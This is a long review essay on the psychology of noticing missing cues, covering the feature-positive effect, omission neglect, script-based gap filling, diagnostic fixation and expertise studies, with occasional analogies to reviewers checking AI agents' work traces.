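Expertise and stance take effect through attention, by determining what a person watches and what they ignore. Some experts manage their attention in a way that is particularly useful for catching absences. Nothing signals that an expected event has failed to happen, so they decide in advance how long to wait rather than count on noticing it. One wildland firefighter said that when things are moving more slowly than he expected, "I set an egg timer in my mind." If conditions keep getting worse, he withdraws. Similarly, a surgeon who removes gallbladders through small incisions switches to an open operation if the team has not positively identified a certain duct within another five minutes.

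### Seeing the cue and changing the frame

The boldest claim in *Problem Detection* is that noticing a subtle cue and reframing the situation may be the same act. Klein, Pliske and colleagues think that, for the nurse, seeing that the baby's skin was mottled was the same as realizing that the baby might be in trouble. They reject the usual view, in which she first saw the mottling, then considered what it might mean, and then suspected an infection. The trainee could probably have told mottled skin from normal skin if asked, but she lacked an alternative picture of the baby, as one who was falling ill, into which the mottling would fit.

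This sounds circular, since the nurse suspects an illness because she notices the cue, but notices the cue because she already suspects an illness. The paper raises this difficulty and connects it with a question that the philosopher Harald Höffding wrote about in the nineteenth century, which is how anyone can recognise a thing before knowing what it is. The paper's reply is that the puzzle comes from thinking that recognition runs only upwards, from raw sensation to meaning. If what people already know shapes what they see from the beginning, neither the cue nor the new frame has to come first.

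The reply seems logically sound. The nurse had learned what sepsis looks like, and had formed the habit of checking babies for it, long before she walked past this incubator. Neither the knowledge nor the habit depended on her noticing anything about this baby, so the explanation is not circular.

Treating noticing and reframing as one act makes the theory harder to test. Anyone who misses a cue has then by definition failed to reframe, so no incident could count against the claim. Researchers could avoid this problem by measuring or changing the factors involved beforehand. For example, they could give some people an alternative frame, or put some of them on the alert, and see whether those people detect more. The paper recommends experiments of this kind on stance, expertise and attention.

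The charge of circularity applies less to absent cues than to the nurse's case. The cruiser commander could notice the silence without suspecting a false alarm. Because he took the report seriously, he expected the warnings from other ships that a real missile would have set off. The fire captain expected the room to cool because he thought he was spraying the main fire. In both cases the expectation came from the mistaken frame, and its failure gave the first reason to doubt that frame. The observer needs a frame definite enough to predict from, but can find the right one later, as the captain did only after he had left the building.

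This view makes it important for people to form their own picture of a situation. In 2005, long before anyone delegated office work to AI agents, Klein, Pliske and colleagues used it to predict that people given a computer's appraisal of a situation would be slower to detect the early signs of a problem than people who had to work out for themselves what was going on.

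## The view that missing things are hard to notice

The cruiser commander noticed that no warnings had come because he knew to expect them. Many experimental psychologists would regard him as an exception. They think absence is by nature a weak signal, because a present feature reaches the senses and can draw attention, while the observer has to think of an absent one unprompted. Most of the evidence comes from simple laboratory tasks, the first of which used pigeons.

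### Learning from an absence

In the late 1960s H. M. Jenkins and Robert Sainsbury trained pigeons to tell apart two displays that were identical except that one had an extra mark, such as a black dot on a lighted disc. Some birds got food for pecking at the display with the mark, others for pecking at the display without it. Sainsbury (1969) reported in *The Role of Distinguishing Features in Discrimination Learning* that the birds rewarded at the marked display learned the difference and the others did not. Animals and people learn more easily when the presence of something predicts an outcome than when its absence does. This is called the *feature-positive effect*, and researchers later found it in rats, monkeys and honeybees.

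Tufts University's *Concepts*, a teaching page, describes a version that anyone can run with pencil and paper. The tester writes out 20 pairs of three-digit numbers, such as 724 and 639, with a 4 in exactly one number of each pair. The tester should vary which side the 4 is on, or players can win by always choosing the same side. The player sees one pair at a time, guesses which number is correct, and learns at once whether they were right. For some players the correct number is always the one with the 4, and for others it is always the one without. Five right answers in a row count as having learned the rule. According to the page, the vast majority of students learn to pick the 4 within ten pairs, and hardly anyone learns to avoid it within 20.

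The page gives no data, but Newman, Wolff and Hearst measured the difference in adults in 1980. They showed people cards with four symbols each, asked them to guess whether each card was "good", and then told them the answer. *Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect* (Rassin, 2023) reports that people needed 17.8 cards on average to discover that a triangle made a card good, and 62.9 to discover that the lack of a triangle did.

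Both tasks give people enough information to find the rule. Someone learning the harder rule sees a triangle on every bad card and could work out that triangles make cards bad. People seem to look instead for something that the good cards have in common, which is only that they have no triangle.

The effect is much smaller in some versions. Rassin gave 82 students ten one-page puzzles. Each page showed ten groups of symbols, some with a picture of a cat, and the students had to find what predicted the cat. On average, they solved 2.93 of the five puzzles in which the answer was a symbol's presence and 2.52 of the five in which it was a symbol's absence. About 40% of the students showed the effect, 40% showed no difference, and 20% did better with absences. The difference was probably small partly because the students could see all ten groups at once and take as long as they liked, so they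 did not have to rely on memory. The two kinds of puzzle were also mixed together, and solving one with an absence may have taught students to look for absences in the others.

In a 1982 experiment by Richardson and Massel, which Rassin also describes, the same people needed 39 trials to learn a rule based on the presence of one letter and 59 to learn a rule based on the absence of another. The difference disappeared if they first learned that a letter's presence mattered and then had to learn that the same letter's absence did. Practice may have helped, but much of the difficulty seems to lie in working out which of the many missing things to consider. *Reducing the feature positive effect by alerting people to its existence* (Rassin, 2014) found that a general hint that the solution might lie in something absent also made the effect smaller.

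### Searching for what lacks a feature

Absences can be hard to find even for people who know exactly what to look for. Treisman and Souther (1985), in *Search Asymmetry*, showed eight students displays of 1, 6 or 12 circles. The students had to find either a circle with a short vertical line through its base among plain circles, or a plain circle among circles with such lines. In both conditions, the line was the only difference between the target's shape and that of the other circles.

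Each additional circle in the display added 4.0 milliseconds to the time students took to find the circle with the line, and 19.7 milliseconds when they were looking for the circle without one. Going from one circle to twelve therefore slowed the students by about 44 milliseconds in the first case and 217 in the second. With twelve circles on display, they also missed 13.9% of the plain circles. Their error rate in every other condition was below 4%.

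Treisman and Souther explain the asymmetry by proposing that early vision registers simple features across the whole scene at once, without recording which object each belongs to. If only one line is in view, any activity in the part of the visual system that detects lines is enough to show that the target is there. When every circle but one has a line, that activity doesn't reveal the target, so the observer has to check the circles one at a time. The search times when there was no target fit this account. Each extra circle added 38.9 milliseconds, about twice the 19.7 it added when there was a target, as expected if people check every circle before giving up but on average find a target about halfway through.

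Searching for a plain circle is not quite searching for a missing object, because the circle is visible. The nearest equivalent in an agent's trace is a list of twelve database changes, all but one marked as approved. A reviewer would probably take longer to find the one unapproved change than to find one approved change among eleven unapproved ones.

### Judging on partial information

Frank Kardes, David Sanbonmatsu and other consumer psychologists have studied omission neglect in people's judgments of products. Someone who knows three good things about a camera has less reason to be sure of its quality than someone who knows eight, and should rate it closer to the middle of the scale. But in a 1992 experiment by Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and Herr, people who knew little about cameras rated a camera about as highly, and as confidently, on a few good features as on many, though they considered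 the missing features important. Their ratings became moderate only when the experimenters made them aware that something was missing.

*Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, 2003) offers the explanation that people without settled criteria take them from whatever information they receive. In the study, 171 students each read four comments about a bicycle. Some read about its cornering, comfort, frame and paintwork, and others about its components, warranty, weight and ride. The experimenters then took the comments away and asked which features matter most in judging *any* bicycle. On average, students listed 2.25 features from the set they had read and 1.23 from the other set. The few students who knew a lot about bicycles listed about as many from each.

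If the same thing happens with agents' reports, a long account of how many tests passed may lead the reader to judge a database job mainly by its tests. The reader would then find the job satisfactory and never think about backups.

People also fill gaps with guesses. Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, showed 39 students an advertisement that listed four virtues of a pen, such as writing smoothly. The students then rated eight features, including four that the advertisement had left out, such as smear-proof ink. Students in a neutral mood rated the unmentioned features 5.1 out of 7. Students put in a good mood rated them 4.3 and were less inclined to buy the pen. The two groups rated the advertised features about the same. Mantel and colleagues conclude that a good mood helps people detect omissions. That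 is possible, but the sample was small and this experiment did not ask anyone whether they had noticed a gap. The neutral group's guesses are more relevant here, because they show how people can fail to lower their judgment of a product when information is missing.

Several changes to the task reduce omission neglect. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues found that people made less extreme judgments when they saw a second product described by different features, or when they thought about their criteria before reading. Thinking in concrete terms also helps, according to *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation* (Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues, 2014). These changes all seem to bring the missing item to mind. Even this may not be enough when someone has left the information out on purpose. *Missing Product Information Doesn’t Bother Consumers as Much as It Should*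 describes experiments in which people were much too forgiving of sellers who withheld relevant facts.

### Missing evidence in criminal cases

In 2001 a Dutch court convicted a man of murdering a ten-year-old girl. He had confessed during a long interrogation and soon retracted it. Investigators had searched the scene thoroughly and found none of his DNA, but the judges gave its absence little weight. He spent about four years in prison before another man, whose DNA was at the scene, admitted the crime. *The Feature Positive Effect in Legal Decision Making* (Eerland, 2012) uses the case to introduce experiments on whether people underrate the absence of evidence.

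Line-ups show that a failure to find something can be informative. In data that Wells and Lindsay analysed in 1980, 84% of witnesses identified the suspect when he was the culprit, and 60% identified him when he was innocent. An identification was therefore 1.4 times as likely if the suspect was guilty (84% against 60%), while a failure to identify him was 2.5 times as likely if he was innocent (40% against 16%). The innocent man in these data was unusually easy to mistake for the culprit, so the figures should not be taken as typical, but Eerland cites a later review of 94 experiments that also found such failures informative. People tend to underrate them. Participants in *Presence bias and the insensitivity to the diagnosticity of nonidentifications* (2013) thought a witness picking a foil, one of the other people in the line-up, was more informative than a witness picking nobody.

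In one of Eerland's experiments, 188 law students read a 22-page file about a fistfight. Some also read that police had looked for three further pieces of evidence against the suspect, such as his fingerprints on the victim's clothes, and had found either all of them or none. Students who read nothing about a further search put the chance of guilt at 68% on average. Successful searches raised it to 84%, but failed ones lowered it only to 67%. The experiment also included searches for evidence in the suspect's favour. Across all the searches, finding evidence had a greater effect than failing to find it, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Decisions to convict showed no such bias.

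People may be right to change their estimates only slightly after a failed search. Suppose, to invent some figures, that an attacker leaves usable fingerprints on clothing 20% of the time, and that an innocent man's prints turn up there 1% of the time. Finding prints should then raise a 68% chance of guilt to about 98%, while finding none should lower it only to about 63%. Eerland relied on a pilot study in which students judged the present and absent evidence equally strong, but their opinions do not establish how often attackers leave prints. A later experiment compared the presence and absence of the same 30 pieces of evidence. On average, present evidence moved estimates of guilt by 3.5 points and absent evidence moved them by 2.4. This comparison is fairer but has the same weakness.

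The results on memory are harder to explain as good reasoning. Students read 32 short sentences, half reporting that something was present and half that something was absent, such as "Fingerprints of the suspect were absent on the victim". When the sentences concerned investigations that might clear the suspect, students later recalled 39% of the presences and 20% of the absences. When the investigations might incriminate him, they recalled 29% of each. In both cases, students reported using fewer absences than presences in their decision, and they were more likely to disregard an absence they remembered than a presence they remembered.

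Eerland also tried warning people. One group of students read a one-sentence warning that failing to find evidence can be as informative as finding it. They were much more likely than a control group to mention at least one absence among their reasons, but their estimates of guilt hardly differed (72% against 76%). In a second experiment, with a different case, students read a longer warning that explained the bias and gave an example about DNA. Their estimates were lower than the control group's (38.5% against 45.6%). The example concerned a suspect whose DNA was missing, so it may simply have made the students more lenient. The experiment did not include a strong case against a suspect, so it could not rule this out.

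Like Hahn and colleagues with their hospital notes, Eerland stated each absence outright, so nobody had to notice one. *Evaluating Negative Forensic Evidence*, a study of jurors, calls evidence *negative* if police test a defendant for gunshot residue and find none, and *missing* if they never run the test. Eerland's students read about negative evidence. An agent that writes "I looked for a backup and found none" also gives its reviewer negative evidence, but the engineer's trace contained nothing about backups.

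### Attention, memory and coming up with the missing item

These findings suggest different reasons why the engineer might overlook the missing backup. One is that nothing at that point in the trace attracts her attention. If so, she could miss the gap even though she knows the backup should be there, just as Treisman and Souther's students missed plain circles. She would also miss it more often in a long trace than in a short one. An empty row labelled "backup" would help by giving her something to see.

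Memory could also be the problem. Recognising a line on the screen is easier than recalling whether a line appeared several screens earlier. If so, the engineer should do better when the whole trace fits on one screen, and worse after an interruption. Eerland's results suggest that the engineer might also notice the gap early but forget it by the time she writes her verdict.

Eerland tested whether this forgetting happens because people process absences less thoroughly in the first place or because absences take more mental effort. Students who read every sentence aloud three times remembered more overall but still recalled fewer absences than presences (41% against 45%). In the test of mental effort, students held four digits in mind while reading. They did equally well on the digits whether the sentence reported a presence or an absence, and again recalled fewer absences. Eerland concludes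 that the difference arises later, perhaps because people form a less vivid picture of something that isn't there. The groups were small, so poor processing may still contribute.

The third possibility is that the engineer never thinks of a backup. A trace leaves out an unlimited number of things, and she has to come up with the right one herself. On this explanation, the length of the trace matters little compared with whether something reminds her of backups. The results of Richardson and Massel fit this explanation well, and so do the experiments in which signalling a gap made people's ratings more moderate.

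A simple test would be to ask reviewers, "Did the agent make a backup?" If they had failed to think of it, nearly all should now answer correctly. If attention is the problem, some should still fail to notice that there was no backup, especially in a long trace. If memory is the problem, their answers should depend on whether they can look at the trace again. For agents' traces, the biggest of these problems is probably failing to think of the missing step, since a reviewer who thinks of a backup can search the trace for the word.

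### The naturalistic reply

One reply, based on the recognition-primed decision model, is that the people in these laboratory studies had no rich expectations to be violated, since nobody has a reason to expect a triangle on a card. Margolis (2008) makes a related argument in *A note on neglect defaulting*, that people routinely ignore possibilities that are usually safe to ignore. In familiar settings they are good at recognising when to stop ignoring one, but in artificial puzzles even sophisticated people make obvious mistakes.

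This is a good answer to the experiments on the feature-positive effect, which measure how long people take to *discover* that an absence matters. The commander at the plastics factory already knew what the smoke should do, so he didn't have to make such a discovery. If anything, the experiments bear on how experts acquire this knowledge. Trial and error would be a slow way to learn absent cues, so experts may depend more on understanding causes, such as why water turns smoke white.

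An experiment by Agostinelli and colleagues, which Eerland describes, also supports the reply. People looked at line drawings and later judged whether new versions were the same. Those who did not know a test was coming were better at detecting additions than deletions, while those who did know were better at detecting deletions. The researchers proposed that people who expected the test used the original drawing as the standard for judging the new one, so a missing part stood out.

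The reply is less convincing about products. Most of the students knew little about bicycles or cameras, but presumably all of them had used a pen, and many had smeared ink. Familiarity with pens did not stop the neutral group from thinking well of features they knew nothing about. A naturalistic researcher could fairly answer that nobody expects an advertisement to be complete. Noticing an omission then depends on expecting a particular source to mention a particular item, and general knowledge of the subject may not create that expectation.

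The reply does not explain the visual search results, because Treisman and Souther's students knew what they were looking for. It also does not explain why Eerland's students forgot absences that the text had stated. Healy's 1981 study of spelling errors, also in Eerland's review, is especially hard for it to explain. Healy asked people to circle the misspellings in two prose passages. They overlooked more errors when the wrong letter lacked part of the right one, as when "c" replaced "e", than when it had an extra part, as when "o" replaced "c". Fluent readers know common words at least as well as fire commanders know house fires, and that knowledge should have made the incomplete letter stand out. It may instead have led them to see the missing stroke as if it were there.

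## The view that expectations can hide what is missing

People can mentally fill in whole actions missing from a familiar sequence, just as Healy's readers may have filled in the missing stroke in a familiar word. Knowing what should happen helps a person notice when it hasn't, but it can also lead them to assume that it has, or give them a good reason not to worry that it hasn't.

### Steps the reader supplies

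In psychology, a *script* is a person's knowledge of how a routine event unfolds. According to *The Representation of Scripts in Memory* (Abbott, Black and Smith, 1985), people use scripts to predict what comes next and to fill gaps in what they read. A diner who expects a waiter notices when none comes, but someone reading a story about the same dinner is more likely to assume that one did, since somebody must have taken the order.

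Bower, Black and Turner (1979) tested whether readers later confuse such assumptions with what they read. They wrote three short stories for each of nine routines. In the stories about seeing a health professional, John goes to a doctor, Bill to a dentist and Harry to a chiropractor. Each story was about eight lines long and left out most of the routine's 20 or so steps. John checks in with a receptionist, for example, but Bill's story never mentions one. Each student read one story about some of the routines, two about others and three about the rest.

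In one experiment, 18 students read stories about routines, worked on something else for 20 minutes, and then wrote down what they remembered. They were asked to be accurate. When they had read one story about a routine, 19% of the actions they wrote down belonged to the routine but were not in the story. The figure was 31% after two stories about the routine and 28% after three.

In another, 45 students saw a list of sentences half an hour after reading and rated how sure they were that they had read each one, from 1 (very sure they had not) to 7 (very sure they had). Sentences from the stories averaged about 5.5, and false ones about 1.8. Unstated steps of the routine averaged 3.91 after one story, just below the midpoint, and 4.81 after three. So the students were unsure whether they had read these steps when they had seen one story, and leaned towards thinking they had when they had seen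 three similar ones.

Some test sentences described steps that none of the stories had stated, such as walking into the office. Ratings for these rose from 3.49 after one story to 4.75 after two or three, so readers weren't only mixing up John with Bill. Bower and colleagues separated out these sentences only afterwards and had not balanced them across conditions, so this result is less secure than the main one.

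Their explanation is that reading leaves two kinds of memory. One is a record of the particular sentences, which fades. The other is raised activity in the general script, where a step the text states becomes more active than one the script only implies. Once the record of a sentence is gone, people judge by the activity. Other stories about the same routine add to that activity, which makes an unstated step feel familiar.

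A reader who assumes that John walked into the doctor's office is right, because writers leave out steps that readers can supply. But when a record of work lacks a step, the step may not have happened, and the engineer who mentally fills in a missing backup line has assumed the one thing she needed to check. The results also suggest that she is most likely to do this if she has read many sound records of the same kind of job. On the naturalistic view, that same experience should make the gap stand out.

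The students had no text in front of them and no reason to look for omissions, whereas the engineer can scroll back. The danger is therefore greatest when she writes her verdict from memory. More detail in the text may also help. In a pilot study, Bower and colleagues expected that stating more of the actions in a scene would make readers more likely to "recognise" an unstated action from it, but they found the opposite.

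In a frame, as Sieck and colleagues use the term, an empty slot could alert a person to a gap. But a script can also fill the slot with its usual content, so the person never sees it as empty. Neither view explains which will happen.

### Explaining away what does not fit

A person can also notice an absence and then explain it away. Véronique De Keyser and David Woods studied fixation among operators in nuclear power plants and steel mills, in real and simulated emergencies. The operators' first interpretation was usually correct, or at least plausible, when they formed it. They went wrong later, when the situation changed or new evidence came in and they discounted it. *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit* (Rankin, Woltjer and Field, 2016) similarly describes fixation among pilots as a tendency to rationalise anomalies until they fit the current frame.

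Sometimes the rationalisation is sound expert knowledge. The naval commander who mistook six aircraft for the lead flight of a 40-aircraft raid knew that large raids often fly in small groups. The six were about 250 miles away when he heard of them. His side sent four aircraft to intercept them, launched others to prepare for the main raid, and shot down all six about 200 miles out. The cruiser then detected the main raid coming from another direction, too late to intercept it at a safe distance, and had to fight it at much closer range.

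The naval commander could learn almost nothing from the six aircraft, because a lead flight and a decoy would look the same. Only the continued absence of the other 34 could have shown which it was, and only if he had an idea of when they were due. The commander at the plastics factory expected white smoke within a minute. In the published account, the naval commander's expectation has no such deadline, so the absence of the other aircraft could not contradict it.

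In *LCS*, a study first presented in 1980, Feltovich, Johnson and colleagues observed doctors explaining away an absent cue. Twelve people read aloud the file of a child with a heart defect, line by line, and said what they were thinking. Four were medical students, four trainees, and four experts. Two of the experts had more than 20 years' experience, and the other two were completing their specialist training.

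The file was a "garden path" case, in which early findings suggest the wrong disease. The child had aortic stenosis, an obstruction to the blood leaving the heart, located just below the aortic valve. In the common form, the valve itself is too tight. A murmur and a vibration in the chest pointed to the common form, but a tight valve usually clicks as it opens, and the file listed the absence of a click.

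Eight of the twelve diagnosed the common form. Two of them, both students, thought that the missing click supported this diagnosis, which was a factual error. Two others did not comment on what the missing click meant for the diagnosis. The remaining four, including the two less experienced experts, correctly said that the missing click counted against the common form, but then diagnosed it anyway.

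The transcripts of two of these four, a student and a trainee, show how they came to dismiss the missing click. Both were puzzled by it until they read that an X-ray showed an enlarged aorta. They seem to have believed that a tight valve enlarges the aorta and that the enlarged aorta makes the click. Once the X-ray confirmed the enlargement, they stopped worrying about the click, and the student suggested that whoever examined the child might have failed to hear it. In fact, a tight valve causes both signs separately, so an enlarged aorta is no reason to disregard a missing click. Feltovich and colleagues traced the error to the introductory textbook.

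In a later garden-path study of children's heart specialists (2001), Feltovich and others called the arguments people use to explain away discrepant findings *knowledge shields*. The name is apt because these arguments depend on knowledge, and someone who had never heard of an enlarged aorta couldn't have used it to dismiss the click.

Both of the most experienced doctors gave up the common form when they read about the click. One had just said, "Until proved otherwise, now, he must have valvular aortic stenosis." He then read the next line and turned to the two rarer forms. Six of the eight who got the case wrong never mentioned the correct form while reading, though all six could describe it when asked afterwards. Having an alternative in mind probably makes it easier to drop a diagnosis. But it is not enough by itself, because one of the less experienced experts compared all three forms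 on five findings and still chose the wrong one.

### The blocked breathing tube

Those doctors were reading about a child they could not treat. *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) analyses a study in which Jenny Rudolph watched 39 advanced anaesthesia trainees handle an emergency in a simulated operating room. The patient, a computer-controlled mannequin, represented a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix out. Mucus had partly blocked her breathing tube, and her oxygen level was falling. Asthma, a collapsed lung and other problems were plausible at first, but some of the evidence contradicted each of them.

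Treating the wrong problem produced no lasting improvement. The lack of recovery was an absent cue, like smoke that fails to turn white, because the patient should have recovered if the diagnosis was right. Rudolph sorted the doctors into four groups by how they worked.

| Group | Doctors | Diagnoses considered | Times they considered their favourite | Different treatment steps for a diagnosis | Resolved the problem |
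|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Vagabonding | 17 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 7 |

The middle columns are averages. The fixated doctors did consider other diagnoses, but kept returning to the same one. *Modeling the Dynamics of Time-pressured Diagnostic Sensemaking* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2007) reports that most of them repeated a single treatment and took the results as support for their diagnosis. The "vagabonding" doctors jumped between diagnoses and seldom tested any properly. The adaptive doctors worked through the standard steps for a diagnosis and moved on when these failed.

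The middle columns partly restate Rudolph's definitions, because she defined the groups by this behaviour. Still, it is striking that more doctors failed by wandering than by fixating. Rudolph's *Into the big muddy and out again* attributes the failures to limits in reflection, communication and the ability to monitor one's own thinking, rather than to weak technical knowledge.

Morrison and colleagues then built a computer model of a doctor to see how one process could produce such different results. The doctor's favourite diagnosis starts with a plausibility of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. As its plausibility rises, the doctor gives less weight to new evidence, so the plausibility can rise further. Meanwhile, treatment steps slowly generate evidence, and a rival diagnosis becomes more plausible while the patient remains ill. If the rival becomes more plausible than the favourite, the doctor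 switches to it and starts again. In the main simulations, the first three diagnoses are wrong and the fourth is right.

When belief strongly reduced the weight of evidence, the simulated doctor stuck with the first diagnosis for good. When the effect was very weak, the doctor rejected the three wrong diagnoses and then the right one, because a new diagnosis overtook it before the treatment steps had produced enough support for the right one. With a moderate effect, the doctor reached the fourth diagnosis, which was correct, and kept it. Carrying out treatment steps faster could also help a doctor settle on the right diagnosis instead of continuing to switch.

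The model was designed to reproduce the patterns that Rudolph saw, so reproducing them isn't independent evidence. But the model does show that some resistance to contrary evidence can be useful when evidence takes time to arrive.

### Whether explaining away builds resistance

In their article on problem detection, Klein, Pliske and colleagues make a bolder prediction about resistance. Suppose an operator is 95% sure that she understands the state of a plant. She then sees five small, independent anomalies, each twice as likely if she is wrong. Together they should lower her confidence to about 37%. If she then sees a decisive sign that is 20 times as likely if she is wrong, her confidence should fall to about 3%.

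If she has explained away all five anomalies, she will still be 95% sure when the decisive sign appears. If she gives that sign its full weight, her confidence should fall to about 49%. The prediction is that she will give it less weight, so she may stay at 80% or 90% and abandon the frame only later and all at once. Klein, Pliske and colleagues call this *nonlinear resistance*, because belief does not fall in proportion to the evidence.

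An experiment could test nonlinear resistance by showing two groups the same decisive sign, after first showing one group a series of minor anomalies. If people simply add up evidence, the group that saw the anomalies should end up less confident in the original frame than the other group, whereas nonlinear resistance predicts that it will end up more confident. The decisive sign should come from a new source, since an operator who has blamed five odd readings on a faulty gauge has good reason to ignore a sixth from the same gauge.

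No one appears to have published this experiment. Klein, Pliske and colleagues offered the idea in 2005 as a question for future research. Three years later, Morrison and colleagues needed to know how quickly people discount evidence as their confidence grows. They found earlier research "surprisingly silent" on the exact form of the relationship, and tried several versions in their model. *Avoiding premature closure and reaching diagnostic accuracy* comes fairly close. Its 75 participants, including medical students and residents, read cases in which inconsistent information appeared midway. But its question was what helps people reach the right diagnosis despite such information. The experiment looks feasible, because psychologists already use puzzles to induce fixation in the laboratory, as *No simple fix for fixation errors* describes.

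The studies of process operators offer some indirect support for nonlinear resistance. People who arrived late in an emergency often diagnosed it correctly when those already there could not, and these newcomers had not spent an hour explaining things away. However, they had also never held the mistaken frame, and they saw the later evidence at the outset. These differences could explain their success without nonlinear resistance.

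### The nurse who distrusted the test

The nurse who suspected low blood sugar in a large newborn also explained away contrary evidence, but her suspicion was right. Large babies are more prone to the condition, and this one had been with her mother for almost two hours, an hour longer than usual. As the strip tests kept giving acceptable readings, the nurse wondered whether the strips had failed, or whether she had left the blood on for too short a time or rinsed it off with hot water instead of cold. When someone from the laboratory came to the unit on other business, the nurse asked them to draw blood for a proper test, which showed a very low level.

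Until that result came back, her behaviour looked much like that of the fixated anaesthetists. She had a favourite diagnosis, repeated one procedure, and found reasons to discount what it showed. People call this behaviour expertise or fixation depending on whether it succeeds, but the distinction is useful only if they can draw it before they know the outcome.

Some invented figures show why her doubts were reasonable. Suppose the baby's appearance made her 80% sure of low blood sugar, and that a strip reads normal for 10% of babies who have it and 95% of those who do not. If the errors were independent, three normal readings would reduce her confidence to about 0.5%, and she would have been stubborn to persist. But if there is also a 10% chance that the whole batch is faulty and always reads normal, the first normal reading reduces her confidence to about 44% and the second to about 32%.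 The third barely changes it, because a faulty batch would produce any number of normal readings. At 32%, another strip is a waste of time, but a laboratory test is well worth having.

This suggests looking at whether a person's explanation can be checked, and whether they check it when they can. The nurse's explanation implied that a different kind of test would give a different answer, and when she had the chance she asked for one, which could have proved her wrong. The student who thought that somebody had failed to hear a click also had a checkable explanation, but the experiment gave him no way to have the child examined again. A fixated anaesthetist who gives the same treatment yet again has not checked the explanation behind it.

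The number of separate excuses may also matter. The nurse could explain every normal result with only one assumption, that the strip readings were wrong. The student pilot who flew off course over Ohio supposed that a town had grown since the map was made, and then had to overlook a runway that pointed the wrong way. Each new excuse makes the whole story less likely. If four unrelated excuses each have an even chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 6%.

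These signs are plausible, but nobody seems to have tested whether they predict who will turn out to be right. The nurse's story can't show that they do, because interviewers who use the critical decision method ask for incidents in which experience made a difference. They are less likely to hear about a nurse who distrusted a normal reading, asked for a laboratory test and learned that the baby was fine. People may also be poor at applying the signs to themselves. *On Reducing Fixation Errors*, from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF), warns that both trainees and experienced staff find fixation errors difficult to identify.

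### The case for committing early

Even if frames can blind people, naturalistic researchers don't think the remedy is to keep an open mind for longer. Rankin and colleagues explain that, on this view, an early frame guides the search for more data, and people without one don't know where to look. Rankin and colleagues also cite research in which people looked for evidence against their hypotheses as well as for them, so having a frame need not mean protecting it.

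A reader's comment on Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake* gives a stronger version of the claim. It says Klein and colleagues found that people who tried to keep an open mind or delay forming a view did worse than experts in nearly every natural setting the researchers examined. If the people keeping an open mind were also less expert, the comparison shows little about the effect of keeping an open mind. A fair test would compare people of equal skill, with some told to keep an open mind and others told to form a view early.

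The simulated emergency offers a better comparison, since all 39 doctors were at a similar stage of training. The 17 who wandered had the widest range of ideas, and none of them cleared the tube. So the naturalistic researchers are right that a wide range of ideas isn't enough. But all 11 fixated doctors, who committed to a diagnosis early, failed too. The successful doctors considered more diagnoses than the fixated ones, took more steps to test each, and stayed with a diagnosis long enough to find out whether it was wrong.

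Expertise also doesn't seem to require committing to a single frame. Morrison and colleagues chose not to base their model on Klein's account, in which people consider one hypothesis at a time, partly because more than half of Rudolph's doctors compared diagnoses side by side. Of the two most experienced doctors in the heart study, one insisted on the common form until he read about the missing click, while the other raised all three forms as soon as the vibration in the chest suggested aortic stenosis. Both knew that a tight valve should click and reached the correct diagnosis.

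## Does experience help people notice what is missing?

Researchers have seldom tested this question directly by showing experienced people and beginners the same scene or document with something missing, and counting how many in each group notice. Most of the evidence that experience helps comes from interviews in which experts describe incidents from their own careers, which can't show what a beginner would have noticed in the same situation. The few experiments that compare the two groups show less benefit from experience than the interviews suggest.

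### What experts' stories can show

The 2005 review of problem detection, which included the cases of the neonatal nurse and the cruiser commander, concluded that in virtually every case people needed expertise to detect and interpret the cues. But it mainly covered incidents with subtle cues, chosen because those problems are the hardest to detect. That selection would make expertise look important even if most problems were obvious to anyone.

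Experts can also describe only the absences they noticed, or learned about later when something went wrong. Suppose a senior nurse and a trainee each encounter 50 meaningful absences in a year, and each notices ten. An interviewer who speaks only to the senior nurse hears about her ten and may conclude that experience has made her good at noticing absences, although the trainee did just as well. The other 40 never come up, because neither nurse knows about them. This problem is probably worse for absences than for visible cues. Someone who ignored a baby's mottled skin may remember it after learning the diagnosis, but someone who didn't notice a silence has little to remember.

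Hindsight is another difficulty. After a floor collapses, the strange quiet of the room above seems like a warning, but interviews about memorable fires leave out the rooms that were just as quiet and whose floors held.

The stories are still good evidence that experts sometimes notice an absence, and they show what knowledge the experts used. They can also produce claims that others can check. *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues*, a study of firefighters, describes Crandall and Getchell-Reiter's (1993) study of 22 neonatal nurses, who had an average of 13 years' experience. The nurses could detect potentially life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests confirmed them. Some of the cues they used had not yet appeared in the nursing literature, so the nurses had probably learned them at work. A hospital could check such cues against its records, including those of babies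 who stayed well. The nurse study is good evidence that experience teaches nurses which signs matter, but it doesn't show how often they notice when an expected sign fails to appear.

### Looking for absences in a list of cues

The firefighter study covered 30 experienced officers, half in the United Kingdom and half in Nigeria. Each described a fire that had tested their expertise. The researchers identified 134 decision points and asked about the cues behind each decision. They found 41 cues, including cracked walls, the colour of the smoke, the direction of the wind and shouts for help from a crowd.

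None of the 41 cues is an absence, but the officers did mention absences. One British crew commander judged that firefighters could safely go in by ladder, partly because of the "lack of flame". The researchers coded this as a visible cue, and it has no separate entry in the final list. A Nigerian crew commander learned that bystanders had tried and failed to put out a fire before he arrived, and he inferred that it would be difficult. He had noticed the absence of an expected result, but the researchers classed it with the crowd's emotional behaviour.

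Other absences are hidden inside broader categories. "Smoke colour" covers black smoke, but it would also cover smoke that fails to turn white when water should have reached the fire. The list also includes the amount of water used so far, on the grounds that a fire must be serious if it has taken 10,000 litres. That inference holds only if the fire has not gone out.

The interview questions may also have discouraged officers from mentioning absences. The interviewers asked about cues with the question of what officers were "seeing, hearing or smelling", which encourages them to name something present. It would have been better to follow up by asking what they had expected to see by then. Without that question, the study can't show how often experienced firefighters rely on absent cues.

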